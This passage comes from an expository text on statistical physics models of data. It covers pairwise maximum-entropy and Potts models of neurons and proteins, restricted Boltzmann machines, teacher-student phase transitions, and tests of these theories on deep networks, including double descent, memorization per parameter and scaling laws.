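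At 40 cells, the pairwise model missed the rare windows in which many cells fire. At 100 cells, its predicted probability that no cell fires was off by nearly a factor of three, although the independent model's was off by many orders of magnitude. A model of all triplets would have needed about 160,000 more parameters. Tkačik and colleagues instead added an energy term that depends only on how many cells fire, which takes about 100 parameters on top of the 5,050 fields and couplings. This roughly halved the error in the predicted triplet correlations, even though the term does not distinguish one triplet from another.

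The recording of 120 cells had about 283,000 time windows and 127,000 different patterns, 118,000 of which occurred only once, so the patterns could not be checked one by one. Tkačik and colleagues instead compared the distribution of energies in the data with the model's prediction, and the two agreed for over 90% of the observed states. Roudi and colleagues were right that groups of 10 cells could not show whether pairwise couplings are enough to describe larger populations, but these couplings still explained most of the activity at 120 cells.

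In *Probabilistic Models, Compressible Interactions, and Neural Coding*, Ramirez, Bialek and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing structure directly by examining how the state of eight retinal cells affects the firing of a ninth, using data from 160 cells. For most cells, a description within 10% of the optimum needed interactions of up to fifth order, with 163 parameters instead of the 9 in a pairwise description. These interactions could still be described simply, because sorting the 256 possible states of the eight cells into 11 to 15 classes preserved all but a few percent of the information about the ninth.

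Pairwise models do better in the mouse hippocampus, where according to Ramirez and colleagues they match the higher-order correlations within experimental error. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) suggests that such successes need not reveal anything special about the biology, because pairwise models also approximate many random, strongly coupled networks well. *Successes and failures of simple statistical physics models* (2021) used a recording of 1,485 mouse neurons to build models of many different groups of 100 cells, which allowed a test of whether firing rates and pair correlations alone guarantee a good fit. Meshulam and Bialek's review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) reports that groups with essentially the same distributions of activity and pair correlations can differ in how well the model works, so its success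 must also depend on other properties of the network.

The full set of 1,485 neurons has 1.1 million pairs but only about 70,000 video frames, or 47 per neuron, which is too few to estimate a dense set of couplings accurately. *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations* (Lynn, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the best tree, with 1,484 couplings. This tree model uses about 0.1% of the pair correlations, yet it correctly predicted that 50 or more neurons are active together about 100 times as often as independent neurons would be. A random tree did no better than the independent model. The best tree underestimates weak correlations, so it summarizes the strongest dependencies rather than mapping the network.

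### Couplings are not synapses

Even a perfect fit to the recorded cells would not show which of them are connected by synapses. Ganglion cells respond to the same movie and share inputs from earlier layers of the retina, and the fitted couplings include both effects. An unobserved cell can also make observed cells appear to interact when no pair of them does.

Suppose that three observed neurons are not connected to each other, but each has a coupling of 1 to a hidden neuron whose field of −1 favours silence. Summing the Boltzmann distribution over the hidden neuron's two states gives every pair of observed neurons a coupling of 0.41. It also adds a term 0.25 s₁s₂s₃ to the exponent, although every coupling in the full network is pairwise. This triplet term would vanish by symmetry if the field were zero.

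Tkačik and colleagues suggest that this effect explains why the average error in the triplet correlations did not grow between 10 and 120 cells, although the number of triplets per fitted parameter rose about twentyfold. Larger groups leave fewer neighbouring cells unobserved, which could offset the growing difficulty of predicting the triplets.

Given a model of how single neurons respond to input, one can sometimes infer their hidden inputs from the interactions between them. *Uncovering hidden network architecture from spiking activities* did this for the visual cortex of monkeys and mice, where triplets of neurons show strong negative interactions. Excitatory inputs shared by pairs of neurons explained these interactions, while inhibition shared by all three did not. *Dynamical and Coupling Structure of Pulse-Coupled Networks in Maximum Entropy Analysis* reports that in model networks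 with sparse connections, a large share of the effective interactions vanish, so these interactions are related to the connections between neurons but not equal to them.

Schneidman and colleagues did not need the inferred couplings to equal the physical connections between neurons, because they wanted to know the probability of each retinal output. The brain has access only to these outputs, whatever produced their correlations. This reasoning is fair for questions about coding, but it does not help anyone who wants a wiring diagram.

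### Residues in contact

For proteins, there is an independent check, because experiments have determined the structures of many of them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists collect related proteins from many species and align them in a table, with one sequence per row and matching positions in the same column. Each entry has 21 possible states, the 20 amino acids and a gap. The model becomes

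P(a) = (1/Z) exp[Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ,aⱼ)],

where aᵢ is the state of column i. Physicists call this a Potts model. The coupling between two columns is now a table with one number for every combination of states.

If a mutation changes the charge or size of one residue, a change in a neighbouring residue may compensate for it, so columns whose residues touch tend to vary together. Correlations also spread along chains of contacts, as in the chain of three neurons, so columns can vary together even when their residues do not touch. Researchers therefore predict contacts by fitting the couplings, reducing each pair's table of couplings to a single strength and ranking the pairs by strength.

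In 2009 Martin Weigt and colleagues used message passing in this way to find residues that touch each other where two bacterial signalling proteins bind. In 2011 Faruck Morcos and colleagues replaced the slow message passing with the mean-field formula and tested it on 131 protein families. The strongest couplings reproduced the overall pattern of contacts in most of these families.

Contact prediction worked with far too few sequences to estimate the couplings individually. A protein of 100 residues has about two million independent coupling parameters, but alignments rarely have more than 100,000 sequences, according to *Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data*. Many of these sequences are also near-copies with a common ancestor. One family in Miyazawa's 2026 study has 259 residues, and therefore more than 13 million parameters, but only 7,687 sequences, which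 count as about 3,500 after similar ones are down-weighted. Contact prediction still works because it penalizes large couplings and typically keeps only the hundred or so strongest pairs.

### Designing enzymes

A fitted Boltzmann machine can also generate new sequences, which is a harder test because the whole sequence has to work. In 2020 William Russ and colleagues fitted one to natural versions of chorismate mutase, an enzyme that bacteria need to make certain amino acids. They sampled artificial sequences from the model, synthesized the genes and put them into bacteria that lacked the enzyme. About 30% of the designs (481 of 1,618) restored growth. Sequences from a model with the same amino acid frequencies at each position but no couplings did not work. The pair statistics therefore carry information needed for a working enzyme, and for this family they are often sufficient.

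Protein design requires a better fit than contact prediction. Miyazawa points out that the precision of predicted contacts hardly changes with the strength of the penalties, so it can't be used to choose them. He instead starts from the energies of random sequences. If these have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance v, the Boltzmann factor at T = 1 shifts the average energy to μ − v. Miyazawa requires the natural sequences to have this average energy, computed from the residue pairs in contact. Several combinations of penalties satisfy the condition, and he picks the one that gives natural proteins the lowest energy. He applied the method to eight protein families.

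### Pairwise couplings inside language models

Deep networks now predict protein structures much better than Potts models. They learn from large collections of known structures, whereas a Potts model is fitted to only one family's alignment. But pairwise statistics still appear in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences without being given any structures. In 2020 Roshan Rao and colleagues predicted contacts from the attention weights of one such model, ESM-1b. For a protein of L residues, they took the L highest-ranked pairs that lie far apart along the chain. On average 41% were true contacts, compared with 39% for Potts models.

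In 2024, Zhidian Zhang and colleagues examined the later model ESM-2 more directly by replacing one amino acid at a time and recording how the model's predictions changed at all other positions. For a protein of 100 residues, this gives a table of four million numbers with the same layout as Potts couplings, and its largest entries again indicate contacts. The model could recover many contacts from only short stretches of sequence around the two residues. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 stores the statistics of pairs of interacting motifs, and found no need to assume that it has learned the physics of folding.

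### Data that no equilibrium process produced

Retinal activity and protein evolution need not settle into a Boltzmann distribution. To test whether this matters for the retina, one can fit both an equilibrium model and the kinetic Ising model for time series to the same recording. Zeng and Aurell did this in *Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data*, using the 20 most active cells of a salamander recording. The two models gave very similar couplings between different cells, so treating the windows as equilibrium samples made little difference for those couplings. Only the kinetic model also has couplings from a cell to itself.

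Protein and genome data usually lack a time series, so one needs a theory of the process that generated them. Zeng and Aurell describe one for populations that evolve by mutation, selection and recombination, the mixing of genes from different parents. Let fᵢⱼ be the effect on fitness of a combination of gene variants at sites i and j, beyond their separate effects. If recombination is fast compared with mutation and selection, the population approaches a Boltzmann distribution with couplings

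Jᵢⱼ = fᵢⱼ/(r cᵢⱼ),

where r is the recombination rate and cᵢⱼ is the probability that an offspring inherits the two sites from different parents. For distant sites cᵢⱼ is about ½, so the couplings are proportional to the fitness effects but not equal to them.

Zeng and Aurell simulated 500 individuals with 25 sites. The typical error of the inferred fitness effects was 0.0020 at r = 0.5 and 0.0026 at both r = 0.1 and r = 0.9. The error is larger at r = 0.1 because the assumption of fast recombination fails, and at r = 0.9 because the couplings are too small to measure well. At r = 0.9, a fitness effect of 0.004 produces a coupling of about 0.009, while the sampling noise in one snapshot of 500 individuals is about 0.045.

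Real populations fall on both sides of this range. In the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, measured ratios of recombination to mutation run from less than 1 to more than 40. Couplings inferred for this species have identified interactions among the proteins that penicillin targets. But the formula requires fᵢⱼ to be smaller than r cᵢⱼ, so it probably fails for the strongest interactions, which are often the ones biologists most want to find.

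## Restricted Boltzmann machines

A fully visible Boltzmann machine has only fields and pairwise couplings, and these missed part of the structure in the retinal recordings. A restricted Boltzmann machine can describe such structure by adding hidden units. It has N visible units vᵢ, which hold the data, and P hidden units h_μ, with probability

P(v, h) = (1/Z) exp(Σ w_iμ vᵢh_μ + Σ bᵢvᵢ + Σ c_μh_μ).

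"Restricted" means couplings run only between the two layers. The hidden units are independent given the visible units, and vice versa, so a computer can update a whole layer at once. The learning rule is the same as before, with vᵢh_μ in place of sᵢsⱼ. The average over the data is easy to compute, but the model's average still requires sampling. Contrastive divergence, a common shortcut, starts from a data example and updates the two layers in turn only a few times.

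Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring effective couplings with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained fully visible and restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The fully visible machine was poor at generating distinct digits, while a restricted machine with a similar number of parameters produced samples that resembled the data.

### Hidden units as stored patterns

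Suppose that the visible units are ±1, there are no biases, and each hidden unit is a Gaussian variable with variance 1/N when uncoupled. Completing the square in the integral over one hidden unit gives

∫ exp(h_μ Σᵢ w_iμvᵢ − Nh_μ²/2) dh_μ ∝ exp[(Σᵢ w_iμvᵢ)²/2N].

Multiplying these factors for all hidden units gives the Boltzmann weight of a Hopfield network at temperature T with patterns ξᵢ^μ = √T w_iμ. Each hidden unit's weights thus correspond to one stored pattern, and its average state is proportional to the network's overlap with that pattern. Adriano Barra and colleagues described this equivalence in 2012. It implies that the Hopfield capacity of 0.138N also limits how many hidden units with random ±1 patterns can serve as separate memories.

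Training such a machine means looking for the patterns that make the data most probable, instead of storing the data themselves with the Hebb rule. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) notes that rotating the set of patterns leaves the likelihood unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the patterns individually. A machine with Gaussian hidden units also has only pairwise interactions between its visible units.

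### Reading interactions from a trained machine

If a hidden unit takes the values ±1 instead, summing over its two states gives 2 cosh(x), where x = Σ wᵢvᵢ. The logarithm of cosh(x) is x²/2 − x⁴/12 + …, so the hidden unit couples the visible units in pairs, groups of four and larger even groups. A bias on the hidden unit adds couplings among odd groups, such as the triplet term that a hidden neuron produced in the previous section.

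The exact coupling of any group of visible spins is the average, over all 2^N configurations, of the exponent times the product of the group's spins, because every other group's term averages to zero. For four visible units, each connected with weight 1 to a single unbiased hidden unit, the coupling is 0.413 for each pair and −0.249 for the group of four. A Gaussian hidden unit of variance 1 would give a coupling of 1 for each pair and no other couplings.

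Many machines use the states 0 and 1, which make it easier to derive closed formulas for the couplings. *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters* (2018) gives such a formula and compares the couplings of a trained machine with those of the 8×8 Ising lattice that generated its data. *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* (2020) obtains the couplings of every order without a series expansion.

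Translating 0/1 couplings into couplings between ±1 spins is error-prone. With v = (1+s)/2, a triplet term Kv₁v₂v₃ also adds K/8 to the coupling of each pair, and higher-order terms contribute too. Training barely constrains these higher-order terms, because a 0/1 term of order n changes the energy only when all n units are on. Decelle and colleagues report that the 2018 formula is unstable on trained machines and often predicts strong interactions that do not exist. They therefore work with ±1 spins from the start. Their method recovered the correct interaction network from samples of sparse models with known fields, pair couplings and triplet couplings. Couplings beyond fourth order are too numerous to compute in practice, since an image of 784 pixels already has 16 billion groups of four.

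For real images, nobody knows the true interactions. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables* (2021) reports that machines trained on MNIST had mostly low-order interactions and outperformed pairwise models only with many hidden units. This may be partly due to the learning algorithm, which typically leaves the weights small, rather than to the images alone.

Matching correlations is a weaker test than matching couplings. Jang, Glass and Chern (2026), in *Learning Degenerate Manifolds of Frustrated Magnets with Boltzmann Machines*, trained a Boltzmann machine on a chain of spins in which no three neighbouring spins may all be equal. Its samples reproduced the chain's oscillating correlations, but different interactions could produce similar correlations.

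### Recovering a teacher's patterns

The teacher is now a restricted Boltzmann machine with N visible and P* hidden units, all ±1. Its weights are βξ*/√N, where the entries of its patterns ξ* are ±1 and β = 1/T*. The student has the same form and draws its patterns from the posterior distribution given M samples of the teacher's visible units. The load is α = M/N.

With such small weights, one sample contains very little information. Its overlap with a pattern is on average β/√N or −β/√N, depending on the state of the hidden unit, and chance alone produces overlaps of about 1/√N. The covariances over many samples are more informative. The samples have variance 1 + β² along a pattern and 1 in directions unrelated to the patterns. According to a standard result on random matrices, the direction of largest variance in the samples starts to align with the pattern when β² exceeds 1/√α, that is,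 above

α = 1/β⁴.

Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, obtains the same threshold with the replica method. If the student knows the teacher's temperature and each machine has one hidden unit, their overlap m satisfies

m = average over z of tanh(s + √s z),

s = β²α × average over z of tanh(β²m + β√m z).

The first equation also appeared in the perceptron with ±1 weights, and s is again a signal-to-noise ratio. For small m, one pass through both equations multiplies m by β⁴α, so m grows from zero if this factor exceeds 1. At β = 1.2, recovery starts at α = 0.48 samples per visible unit. The overlap is 0.36 at α = 1 and 0.92 at α = 4. Halving the teacher's temperature lowers the threshold by a factor of 16.

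The student may also sample its patterns at a temperature T that differs from the teacher's temperature T*. If T is higher than T*, the threshold for recovering the teacher's pattern rises to (TT*)². If T is lower, the student enters a spin-glass phase at α = T⁴ and freezes into patterns unrelated to the teacher's. With T* = 1 and T = 0.5, this phase begins at α = 0.06, although no student can recover the pattern below α = 1. Even a student with enough data can fail if T is too low, but the replica-symmetric calculation is probably inaccurate at such temperatures.

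### More hidden units

With several hidden units, each pair of student and teacher patterns has its own overlap m. The theory also includes the overlaps between patterns within one student and between two independently drawn students. If the teacher's patterns are uncorrelated, the equations split into a separate set for each hidden unit. Recovering ten patterns from one machine then takes no more samples than recovering one pattern from a machine with a single hidden unit. Earlier researchers had conjectured this from simulations, and Hou and colleagues had derived it for two hidden units. Thériault's calculation extends the result to any fixed number of hidden units.

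If the student has more hidden units than the teacher, only P* of them align with teacher patterns, and the others freeze in unrelated directions. Two student units can also share a teacher pattern in metastable solutions. In simulations with 512 visible units, students with ±1 patterns always reached the one-to-one solution at low temperature, even from random starts. Students with real-valued patterns sometimes got stuck near a shared solution when the learning rate fell too quickly.

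Thériault used this setting to test the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains small subnetworks that can be trained alone to similar accuracy. A student with eight hidden units first learned from a teacher with four. Thériault then kept the four student patterns that had grown longest, reset them to their initial values and trained them alone. At first, these approached the teacher faster than four new random patterns, but the random patterns eventually caught up.

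### When the hidden units become distinct

Correlations between the teacher's patterns make learning start earlier. If every pair of patterns has correlation c and the temperatures match, the threshold becomes

α = 1/{β⁴ [1 + (P*−1)c][1 + (P*−1)d]},

where d is the resulting correlation between the teacher's hidden units. For two patterns d = tanh(β²c). At β = 1 and c = 0.3, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.60.

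However, the student does not at first learn the patterns separately. With two hidden units in each machine, it goes through three phases as the load grows:

- Just above the threshold, both student units learn the same pattern, which contains only what the teacher's patterns have in common.
- At a higher load the student's units become different from each other, but each still has the same overlap with both teacher patterns.
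- Finally, each student unit aligns with one teacher pattern.

Specialization in supervised networks also begins from a state in which all student units are equivalent. Here, the student's units stop being interchangeable at one transition and the teacher's patterns at another.

Thériault found the same three phases with three hidden units. The number of student units did not affect the first threshold, but the second came earlier with three student units than with two. A stronger correlation helps the student start learning, but it delays the last transition, making the patterns harder to tell apart. For three or more patterns, the replica calculation predicts that strong correlations can reduce the final overlap considerably, but the simulations did not show this.

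### Teachers with higher-order energies

Thériault also studied a teacher with a single pattern and a polynomial energy of power p, as in dense associative memories. The energy contains only products of pattern entries and spins, so exchanging the pattern and the spins leaves it unchanged. The student's posterior is therefore the distribution of a dense network that stores the M examples, where the teacher's pattern is the state to be retrieved.

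At low temperature the examples lie close to the pattern, and the student can copy them. At high temperature a typical example is unrelated to the pattern, and the student needs on the order of N^(p−1) examples. If the student knows p and T*, its recovery threshold in this regime coincides with the spin-glass transition of a network that stores random patterns, which makes the threshold easier to calculate. For large p, recovery requires T* < √(α/(2 ln 2)), where α now stands for Mp!/N^(p−1).

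The overlap grows continuously from zero for p = 2 but jumps for p ≥ 3. The jump leads to a hard phase like the perceptron's, and Thériault's simulations had to start near the teacher's pattern to reach the predicted overlap.

A student can use a higher power p than its teacher. When the teacher has p = 2, a student with p = 4 tolerates temperatures of order √N, but it needs about N³ examples at those temperatures, compared with about N² at ordinary temperatures.

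The second case also allows an exact calculation of an adversarial attack, a small change to the input designed to cause an error. Suppose that the student starts at the teacher's pattern, except that an attacker has replaced a fraction ε of the entries with those of one stored example. The overlap with the pattern is then 1 − ε and the overlap with the example is ε. At zero temperature, the student returns to the pattern if

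A(1−ε)³ > ε³,

where A is proportional to M/N² and depends on the teacher's noise. The attack must replace half the entries at A = 1 and two thirds at A = 8, so more examples make the student more robust. Simulations with 1,024 spins agreed with the formula. Random changes of the same size do far less damage because they do not favour any stored example.

### Training as a series of phase transitions

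The posterior distribution describes a student at equilibrium, but in practice one trains by gradient ascent from small weights. While the weights are small, the model's visible units are almost uncorrelated, and only the data term of the learning rule matters. For each Gaussian hidden unit, this term is the covariance matrix of the data times the unit's weight vector. The vector's component along each principal direction (an eigenvector of this matrix) therefore grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the variance of the data in that direction.

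Decelle, Furtlehner and co-workers found that the weights align with one principal direction after another. Bachtis and colleagues later showed that the machine goes through a continuous phase transition each time the weights align with a new direction. For one hidden unit, the machine has the same distribution as the uniform magnet, with the average of wᵢ² replacing 1/T. When this average passes 1, the samples split from one cluster into two.

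They also solved a case in which the data form four clusters around ±ξ¹ and ±ξ², two patterns with overlap κ. The data vary more along ξ¹ + ξ² than along ξ¹ − ξ², so the machine first splits its samples into two groups without distinguishing ξ¹ from ξ². The component along ξ¹ − ξ² keeps growing and later splits each group in two. If the clusters are tight and κ = 0.5, the component along ξ¹ + ξ² grows three times as fast as the other, so in a large network the second transition takes about three times as long as the first.

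The singular value decomposition splits the weight matrix of a machine with 0/1 units into pairs of visible and hidden directions, each with a singular value w that gives its strength. Converting both layers to ±1 units divides the weights by 4. A small activity along the visible direction then produces w/4 times as much activity in the hidden layer, which in turn produces w/4 times that amount in the visible layer. The activity sustains itself if w²/16 exceeds 1, so the transition should occur at w = 4.

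Bachtis and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CelebA face photographs and human genome data. They measured the susceptibility, which is N times the variance of the samples' average activity along a direction. In the theory it diverges as 4/(w_c² − w²). The MNIST data followed this curve over several orders of magnitude, with w_c = 4.45 as the only adjustable parameter. The value of w_c was 4 for faces and 5.25 for genomes. The derivation omits the biases, which should raise the threshold, though Bachtis and colleagues expected only a slight increase.

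They repeated the training with data at different resolutions to distinguish a phase transition from a gradual change. The peak grew with the number of visible units as the theory of the uniform magnet predicts. Later directions showed similar peaks near w = 4. In the genome data, where the clusters reflect the individuals' continental origin, the samples split first along one direction and then along a second. The alignment with the principal directions was temporary because the machine later learned better patterns, which the theory does not describe.

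Thériault compares the first two of these transitions with the first two in the teacher-student problem. It is unclear whether the third teacher-student transition, in which each unit aligns with one pattern, has a counterpart when there is no teacher.

### Why sampling slows down

The argument for w = 4 also explains why sampling slows as w approaches 4. One round of updates, hidden layer and then visible layer, multiplies a small deviation along the leading direction by w²/16. The deviation shrinks by a factor of e in about 5 rounds at w = 3.6 and in about 50 at w = 3.96. In an infinite network, the decay time diverges at the transition. Bachtis and colleagues measured this slowdown at the first transition on MNIST and found that it followed the predicted law. They expect it at later transitions too.

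This matters for training because sampling runs that are too short give a wrong gradient. According to Bachtis and colleagues, using another method to pre-train a machine with only a few directions can avoid the first transitions and improves results on clustered data.

After a transition, changing the biases can also make the machine's activity jump. In a machine trained on faces, a field along the learned direction caused such a jump, and the field strength at which it occurred depended on whether the field was increasing or decreasing, as in a magnet below its critical temperature. Bachtis and colleagues suggest that these first-order transitions may explain why parallel tempering, which exchanges samples between copies at different temperatures, works poorly for these machines.

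## Testing the predictions on deep networks

Restricted Boltzmann machines trained on images went through transitions that the theory predicts. Deep networks are further from the solved models because they have many layers, learn from photographs or text, and usually stop training long before they reach equilibrium. Several predictions can still be compared directly with measurements.

### The error peak

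A least-squares student's error on new examples peaks when it has as many weights as training examples. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar peak in deep networks. They trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 15% of the labels with wrong ones. The networks all had 18 layers but differed in width, and each was trained for 4,000 passes through the data. As the width increased, the error on new images fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak was at the width where the networks could just fit all the training labels.

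With correct labels, the CIFAR-10 curve only flattened near that width. But networks trained on photographs in 100 classes and transformers trained to translate showed a peak even without added errors. For some transformer sizes, training on 4.5 times as many sentences raised the test loss, because the larger data set moved the peak towards those sizes.

Nakkiran and colleagues locate the peak by the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, because the number of parameters does not determine its position. This number grows with training time, so a large network's error can also peak and fall again during a single run. The linear theory therefore predicts that a peak occurs, but not where. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the peak has the same cause as in linear regression, but they call the mechanism in deep networks an open problem. *Triple descent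 and the two kinds of overfitting* reports that networks trained on noisy regression tasks can have two peaks, whose relative size depends on how nonlinear the activation function is.

A penalty on large weights can remove the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved this for linear regression with d independent Gaussian inputs. If the teacher's weight vector has length B and the labels have noise variance σ², the best penalty is λ = dσ²/B² for any number of examples. The mean squared error on new data is then σ² plus the average of

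Σ σ²/(γᵢ² + λ), summed over the d directions,

where the singular value γᵢ measures how strongly the training inputs vary along direction i. Without the penalty, a γᵢ close to zero makes the error explode, which happens when there are about d examples. With it, no term exceeds B²/d. An additional example can never reduce a singular value, so it can never increase the error. A well-chosen penalty also removed the peak in convolutional networks, although Nakkiran and colleagues constructed an unusual data distribution for which even the best penalty fails.

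A penalty that is too weak moves the peak but does not remove it. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks that learned modular arithmetic from data with some wrong answers showed a peak with several optimizers, and a stronger penalty shifted the peak to larger networks.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally show no peak. They suggest that explicit penalties and early stopping suppress it. For language models, another reason is the amount of training data relative to how much the model can store.

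### Bits per parameter

A perceptron can store two random labels per real-valued weight. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the corresponding number for transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704, and there is no rule to learn.

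Morris and colleagues measured how much a model had stored by calculating how many bits it takes to encode the training data using the model's predictions, and subtracting this from the total number of bits in the data. The stored amount rose with the size of the data set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no data. These values are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weights that store more.

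Other experiments give different constants. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for two-layer transformers that memorized a random table of integers, and cites an earlier estimate of about 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to a different family of small transformers and finds only 0.78. The closeness of this figure to the 0.833 of a perceptron with ±1 weights is probably a coincidence, since the transformers' weights can take more than two values.

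Transformers thus store information in proportion to their number of weights, as the perceptron does, but with a different constant. The definition of capacity also differs, because the perceptron's requires every label to be correct, whereas Morris and colleagues count partial knowledge. If a model's prediction reduces the number of bits needed to encode a token from 11 to 5, they count 6 bits as stored.

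Morris and colleagues also found that the double-descent peak appears where the information in the data begins to exceed the model's capacity. Most language models are far beyond this point. One model from 2024 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits. Even if each token contained only one bit that the model could not predict from general rules, the data would contain about 500 times as many such bits as the model can hold.

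### Storing facts

Factual recall differs from storing labels because each fact selects one answer among many. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how many facts a single matrix W can hold. Each of p inputs has a random vector e with d components, and each of the p possible answers has a random vector u. The score of an answer is u·We, and for every input the correct answer must have the highest score. In the limit of large d, this is possible up to

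p ln p = d²/2.

The factor d² is the number of weights. The logarithm appears because the correct answer must score higher than every wrong one. For a given input, the scores of the wrong answers are approximately independent Gaussian numbers, and the largest of p such numbers lies about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above zero. This requirement resembles the condition for a perceptron with d² weights and margin κ = √(2 ln p). For large margins, Gardner's capacity is close to 1/κ² examples per weight, which gives p = d²/(2 ln p).

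The actual derivation is harder because all inputs share the same set of answers. Giorlandino and colleagues therefore gave each input its own independent set of wrong answers, solved this version with the replica method, and then proved the result. In 2026 Barnfield and colleagues proved that the original problem has the same threshold. The best matrix raises each correct score just above the scores of the wrong answers. The Hebb rule stores fewer facts because its correct scores vary widely, and even the lowest must exceed the scores of the wrong answers. Matrices trained at finite d store somewhat more than the formula predicts, and the difference shrinks only as 1/ln p.

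With d = 1,000, a million weights can store at most about 46,500 facts, or one fact per 21 weights. The perceptron can store two labels per weight, but each label carries one bit, while a fact that selects one of 46,500 answers carries 15.5 bits. The capacity for facts is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72, bits per weight for any large d.

| System | What it stores | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, real-valued weights | Random labels | 2 |
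| Perceptron, weights of ±1 | Random labels | 0.83 |
| Linear memory (Giorlandino and colleagues) | Random facts | 0.72 |
| Transformers (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Transformers (*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*) | Random table of integers | 2.9 |
| Transformers (Morris and colleagues) | Random token sequences | 3.6 |

The first three rows are exact limits for the best possible weights, and the last three are measurements after training. The value for facts is not a prediction for language models, which spread their knowledge over many nonlinear layers and do not use random vectors.

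### Learning curves and power laws

When a perceptron fits all its examples, its error eventually falls as 1/α, so doubling the number of examples halves the error. Language models improve much more slowly. The part of their loss that more data can remove falls as a power of the number of training tokens. Liu and Gore (2026) report in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the original analysis of DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla models gave an exponent of 0.28, while a replication gave 0.37. Halving this part of the loss therefore takes 12 times as much data with the first exponent, or 6.5 times as much with the second.

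The perceptron's random inputs vary equally in all directions, while real data vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Alexander Maloney and colleagues built this into a solvable model in 2022. As *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it, the variance of the inputs along direction i is i^(−(1+s)), and the student adjusts only the output weights of N random features. For a rough idea of the result, suppose that the target depends equally on all directions and that the student captures the N most variable ones. The remaining error is

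Σ i^(−(1+s)), summed over all i > N,

or about N^(−s)/s. A smooth power law appears because there is always another, slightly less important direction to learn. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) finds that random nonlinear features inherit the exponent of the input data exactly.

This explains why power laws occur, but not the exponents of language models. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* puts s between 0.8 and 1.2 for language, and with these values the rough estimate makes the loss fall too fast. In the full model the exponent also depends on the target, which nobody knows for real text. Language models also learn their features, which are fixed in this model.

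Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from measurable properties of text instead. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β). In P tokens of text, sampling noise hides correlations weaker than about 1/√P, so a model can make use of roughly the last P^(1/(2β)) tokens. If β were 1, it would take four times as much text to double this range. Suppose also that the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its final value as n^(−γ). Inserting the usable range for n shows that the excess loss falls as

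P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 for a collection of simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles, then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The loss fell at the predicted rate, most accurately for models with long contexts. The formula has no adjustable constants, but one of its inputs, γ, comes from a trained network. There are too many possible word sequences to count, so the researchers estimated γ from how a transformer's loss depends on context length. The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns whatever lies within its usable range, which the researchers expect to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

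Liu and Gore argue, on the contrary, that the exponents hardly depend on the data. Language models turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. When the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, the gradients shrink as the model approaches them, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. Limited width and depth add terms proportional to 1/width and 1/depth, and the data affect only the coefficients. This formula fits the published losses of several model families, including Chinchilla, but Liu and Gore call it a hypothesis.

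Both accounts could be right in different circumstances. Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited by the amount of text, with enough parameters and computation to make full use of it. Liu and Gore study training that sees each text about once and is limited by the number of steps. Varying the text while keeping training limited by steps would help decide between the accounts, because only Liu and Gore predict the same exponent for every text.

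### Gaussian stand-ins for images

Most of the solved models assume Gaussian inputs. One can test this assumption by replacing real images with Gaussian vectors that have the same mean and covariance. If a student uses the images only through weighted sums of many pixels, the replacement often works, because these sums are nearly Gaussian. In 2021 Bruno Loureiro and colleagues predicted the learning curves of regularized linear regression on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing this way. They needed the measured covariances, since independent Gaussian pixels would have given the wrong curves.

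A similar replacement works for random features. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) replaces each feature σ(u) with a linear function of u plus independent Gaussian noise. For σ = tanh, the linear part accounts for 93% of the feature's variance. The rest is a nonlinear function of u, but it acts as noise for a student with too few examples to learn nonlinear functions.

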